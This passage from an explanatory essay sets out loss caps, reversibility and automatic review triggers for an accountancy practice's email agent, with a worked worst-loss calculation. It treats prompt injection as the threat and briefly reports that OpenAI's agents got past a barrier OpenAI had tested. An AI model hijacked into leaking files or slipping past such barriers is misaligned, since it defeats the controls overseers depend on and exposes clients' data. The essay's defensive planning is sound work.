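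Some limits on the damage an AI agent can do don't depend on forecasts. An agent that can open only one client's files can't leak 200 clients' files through its own tools, however capable it becomes. A firm can often set such limits even when it can't predict what the model will do.

### Decisions that need no full forecast

A firm can cap its worst loss by deciding how much it could survive losing, then refusing any arrangement that could cost more. The firm needs to know what the agent can reach and how much an attacker's use of that access could cost, but not how likely an attack is.

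Keeping a deployment reversible protects the firm against its own bad forecasts. The firm can try a new feature more safely if staff can still do the work by hand, the records stay in a format that other software can read, and the contract runs month to month. A partner can switch the agent off within minutes, but that doesn't undo harm already done, such as a payroll file going to a stranger, so the firm has to set the cap first.

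The third measure is to decide in advance which events will trigger a review. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable when testing earlier models, and it admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. If a specialist institute can overlook this, so can ten busy accountants. A set date or a supplier's notice of a new model is easier to act on than a general intention to monitor the risk.

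### One rule for the accountancy practice

Suppose the practice has followed the 16-hour plan, so its agent only drafts replies. A year later, its supplier offers a new model that resists prompt injection much better, and the partners want to let the agent send replies by itself again. They will grant the agent a new permission only if the worst loss stays below £30,000, a partner can withdraw the permission within an hour, and it ends after six months or at the first trigger event.

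Ordinary software already sends the simple confirmations, which leaves about 12 replies a day for the agent. The practice sets its mail system to send no more than that, and only to addresses in client records. Each reply can contain one client's papers, so in the worst case every reply would send them to another client.

The partners assume that each affected client would cost them £500 and that the investigation would cost £15,000. If nobody notices for *d* working days, then

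worst loss = £15,000 + (12 × £500 × *d*)

The worst loss would be £27,000 with two working days between checks and £33,000 with three. Someone must therefore read the sent replies at least every two working days, and the mail system must block the agent at weekends. With only a weekly check, the worst loss would be £45,000, and the rule would forbid the change.

This calculation doesn't depend on how well the new model resists injection, so the partners don't have to predict that. Reading 24 sent replies takes about as long as approving 24 drafts, so the new permission would give clients faster answers but save the staff little time. The partners could reasonably decide against it.

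If they go ahead, any of these events would switch sending off until a partner has repeated the calculation:

- The supplier or provider changes the model.
- The agent gains a tool, a connection or access to more files.
- A reply goes to the wrong person, or the agent does something that nobody can explain.
- The supplier reports a breach, or researchers publish an attack on the product.
- The practice's insurer changes what its policies cover.

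A trigger has to switch the agent off automatically, or at least by default. If it only put the matter on the agenda of the next partners' meeting, the agent could keep sending for weeks.

The rule has several weaknesses. The £500 is a guess, and one payroll file may contain details of 60 employees who could each claim compensation. The calculation also assumes that the mail system's limits work, but OpenAI's agents got past a barrier that OpenAI had tested. A thief with the agent's access tokens could read client files without sending any replies. Some triggers also depend on other companies, because the practice can't react to a model change it hasn't been told about.

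Losses from separate permissions can also add up. If the practice granted a second permission with the same possible loss, one hijacked agent could cost £39,000 within two days, even if the cost of an investigation is counted only once. The partners therefore have to apply the £30,000 limit to all the agent's permissions combined. Because the rule doesn't depend on how likely an attack is, it will sometimes forbid a useful feature that would never have caused harm.
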